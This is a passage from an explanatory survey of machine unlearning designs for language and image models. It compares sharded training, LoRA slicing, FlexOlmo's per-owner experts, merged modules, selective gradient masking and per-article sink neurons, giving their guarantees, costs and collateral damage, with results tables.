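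Slices reduce retraining less than shards do. For a single deletion request, they cut the expected retraining by at most a third, however many slices there are. Each stage of training uses all the slices added so far, so the later stages account for most of the computation, and a deletion usually requires repeating them.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting contributors who are more likely to withdraw together in a few small shards. They warn that this could make predictions less fair if those contributors belong to a particular population.

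With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the design handled eight removal requests on shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

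Starting every model from one already trained on public images reduced the accuracy lost to sharding, to about four points in a test with ten shards and 100 categories. But the developer can then remove only the data added after that initial training. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), which studies image retrieval, notes the same limit in its own method, since isolating the data used in later training does not remove what the starting model had already learned.

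Sharding also works poorly for a source that contains information found nowhere else. If only one newspaper reported on a council meeting, only one model in 20 can have learned about the meeting, and the other 19 may outvote that model.

### Sharding for language models

With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but as *SoK* notes, the developer has more models to train and store. According to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), the computation needed to answer a question also grows in proportion to the number of shards, since every model has to process it. With 20 large language models, this added computation could soon outweigh the computation saved on retraining.

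Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, address a different problem, that a service may have to stop while its model is retrained. Their method keeps the shards but separates the slices within each one using LoRA's small sets of added weights. It trains the added weights in the top layer on slice 1, then freezes them and trains those in the next layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. Slice 3 therefore affects only the added weights from layer 3 onwards. If someone withdraws data from slice 3, the operator switches off those weights and keeps the rest, with no retraining.

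A deletion from the first slice trained would disable all the added weights, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With slices A, B and C, the orders could be ABC, CAB and BCA. If somebody withdraws data from A, the first copy loses all its added weights, the second keeps those trained on C, and the third keeps those trained on B and C. The operator switches to the third. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the method never needs more copies than slices, and tested it on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The method covers only fine-tuning data, so anything the model learned in pretraining stays.

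*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) returns to blends that allow subtraction. Its predictor has a fixed part, which captures the overall structure of the data, and a set of running sums that correct the predictions in different regions. Most deletions only require subtracting from the sums, but some require rebuilding the whole predictor. In the basic version, the operator can remove an example's label but not the example itself. Removing both requires learning the fixed part without any data that might be withdrawn, which lowers accuracy.

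### A module for each data owner

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps the sources apart inside a single model. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it in these steps:

1. Train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public text, and give a copy to every data owner.
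2. Each owner adds a second expert next to the public one in each layer, and trains only the new experts and their router entries on its own data. Everything else stays frozen.
3. Collect the owners' experts and router entries in one model. The owners never share their data or train together.
4. To take out an owner's data, delete its experts and router entries.

The router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i\cdot x+b_i$, where $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $r_i$ is the expert's router entry, and $b_i$ slightly lowers the scores of the owners' experts, which were never trained together. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. Each owner's entry depends only on the public model and that owner's data, so deleting an entry leaves all the other scores unchanged, and the remaining model is the same as if that owner had never joined.

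Shi and colleagues also describe an optional final step that slightly weakens this independence. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer tunes all the router entries together on these documents. If an owner leaves after that, the other entries still reflect its choice of documents, so exact removal requires going back to the untuned router. Going back loses little performance, because tuning raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4.

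The complete model has eight experts in each layer, one public and seven trained on data that stand in for private collections. The table compares it with the public model and with ordinary models that were each trained further on only one of the collections.

| Test | Public model | Matching collection only | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
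| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 29.5–41.8 | 52.4 |

Each model trained on a single collection got better at its own subject but worse at most others. The combined model kept most of the gains. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the combined model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

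The FlexOlmo paper also compares a smaller version of the model, with four experts, to a mixture of experts trained jointly on the combined data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. The joint model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation, which was enough for all of it. The 3.7-point gap between FlexOlmo and the joint model trained on all the data roughly measures what the owners lose by training separately, although some of it may come from the extra computation.

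The modules also take up memory, since the full model has 37 billion parameters. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces the memory needed by letting some owners contribute much smaller modules, which an operator can still leave out. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that joining also reveals something about an owner's data, because FlexOlmo's router entries start from the average embedding of the owner's private documents.

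### When frozen layers are not enough

Freezing the shared layers worked for pretraining text, but it can prevent a module from learning new behaviour. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use module scored 20.3 on its own subject, hardly better than with no training. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised the score to 46.4. The mathematics and code modules also went through reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers), with all the shared layers unfrozen. Morrison and colleagues then averaged the different versions of those layers and trained a new router.

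Each row of the table adds one module to those in the row above, so reading upwards gives a fair idea of what happens when an operator leaves one out.

| Modules | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
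| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

Without the safety module, the safety score was 19 points lower, and the other scores differed by less than two points. But some modules also affected scores outside their own subject. Adding the code module lowered the chat score by about five points, and adding the mathematics module raised the safety score by 18, perhaps because the mathematics training data included general instructions.

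In this design, deleting a module's experts would not remove all of its influence, because its data also changed the shared layers. But those layers are a plain average of the modules' versions. If the developer kept each version, they could average the remaining ones again and retrain the router, and the removal would be exact.

### Reserving weights for one subject

Selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, steers what a model learns about one subject into reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues published it in December 2025 as an improvement on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that uses labels on the data to decide which weights each example may update. In their main experiment, they tried to make knowledge of biology removable from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In every block, they reserved for biology one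 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately.

They sorted the text into three groups, with different rules for each:

| Training text | Running the model | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as other subjects | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights change |
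| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights can change |

Under the second rule, the model learns to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero permanently, or keeps one version of the model with them and one without.

Of the text not labelled as biology, 10% was labelled as other subjects and 90% was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two kinds of data filtering. Weak filtering left out the biology articles, while strict filtering also left out the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any level of performance on other subjects, the masked model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. Its final performance on the three adjacent subjects was between that of the two filtered models. Masking slowed learning on general subjects by about 6%, so the developer needs slightly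 more computation to reach the same performance.

They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never seen the articles. This suggests that the knowledge was gone from the masked model, whereas RMU seems to have mostly hidden it.

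### How masking absorbs unlabelled examples

The masked model could know less biology than the filtered ones because of an effect called absorption. Many articles on other subjects contain some biology. A filter that works on whole articles leaves those passages in, and the filtered model learns from them. With masking, the reserved weights already handle biology, so an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes those weights, even though nothing restricts the update to them.

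Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. That percentage was higher for smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

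Absorption is useful for removing a subject, but not for removing a source. If the request is to remove the influence of the biology articles, the retrained reference is the model with weak filtering. The masked model knew less biology than that reference, and had also lost biology that came from articles nobody had asked to remove. Similarly, if a developer reserved weights for one newspaper, those weights might absorb what a second newspaper reported about the same town. Setting them to zero would then damage what the model learned from the second newspaper.

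Masking also does not guarantee exact removal, even with perfect labels. The reserved weights are active when the model trains on unlabelled text, so they affect the gradients for all the other weights. This can pass some of the labelled data's influence to the rest of the model.

### Larger models and more sources

Shilov and colleagues say their models are far too small to show that masking would work at the scale of leading systems. Later experiments have used larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for models with up to 5 billion parameters, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes using gradient routing to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters.

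Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own small module in one model. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching modules on and off gives different users different versions of the model, so one training run can produce five versions that would take five runs with data filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave much the same performance as training on filtered data, which is good evidence that the approach works at a moderate scale. But in the test with the four subjects, about half of the training steps on a subject also updated the shared weights, so removing a module doesn't guarantee that a contributor's influence is gone.

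Giving every source its own module is impractical when there are millions of sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source. Each layer of their model had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article's title determined a random set of 100 sinks, which were active whenever the model trained on that article. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average, so millions of articles can use the same pool.

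Training on an article can change the shared neurons as well as the article's own sinks. But the shared neurons also receive updates from every other article, and those updates interfere with learning a fact that only one article contains. There is less interference in the article's own sinks, so they learn the fact first and leave little for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons.

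To remove an article, the operator stops using its sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, this removed the facts that a model retrained without the article also lacked, and kept those that other articles shared or that the retrained model could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts found only in the article. The model did as well as an ordinary one on four standard tests, so keeping articles separable did not require giving up joint learning in this experiment. However, when the researchers tested the intact model, they switched on the right article's sinks for each question. In ordinary use, the system would have to work out which article a question is about.

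### Comparing the designs

| Design | Guarantee | Cost | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Exact for the data left out | A separate training run for each version | None |
| Sharded training | Exact | Retraining of the affected shards, many models to run, lower accuracy on hard tasks | None compared with the same design without the source |
| Separately trained modules | Exact if the shared layers and the other router entries don't depend on the source | No retraining, but a larger model and some loss compared with joint training | None if the removal is exact |
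| Selective gradient masking | None, but relearning is as slow as after filtering | About 6% slower training | Can remove what other sources taught about the same subject |
| Sinks for each source | None, but close to retraining in tests | The system must choose sinks for every question | Little in a model with a billion parameters |

For a few large contributors who may withdraw, separate modules look like the best choice, because the guarantee is exact and removing a contributor takes no retraining. Masking makes more sense for a dangerous subject spread over many sources, since absorption is then an advantage. Sharding suits small models and tasks with plenty of data.

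All of these designs depend on choosing the right unit of removal. Taint labels can record who contributed what, but the developer still has to decide whether a source is a journalist, a newspaper or a media group. If each newspaper has a module and one journalist withdraws, the developer has to retrain that module or lose the whole newspaper. Very small units can also fail. Suppose every article has its own sinks, and 50 articles from one newspaper name the same council leader. Because the name recurs across articles, the model will probably store it in the shared neurons. Switching off the sinks for all 50 articles would leave the name in place, even if no other newspaper had printed it.

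Later training can also undo the separation. If the developer fine-tunes the shared layers of a combined model while every module is active, each gradient depends on all the modules, so the shared layers pick up some influence from every owner. To keep an exact guarantee, the developer would have to repeat that fine-tuning without the withdrawn module.
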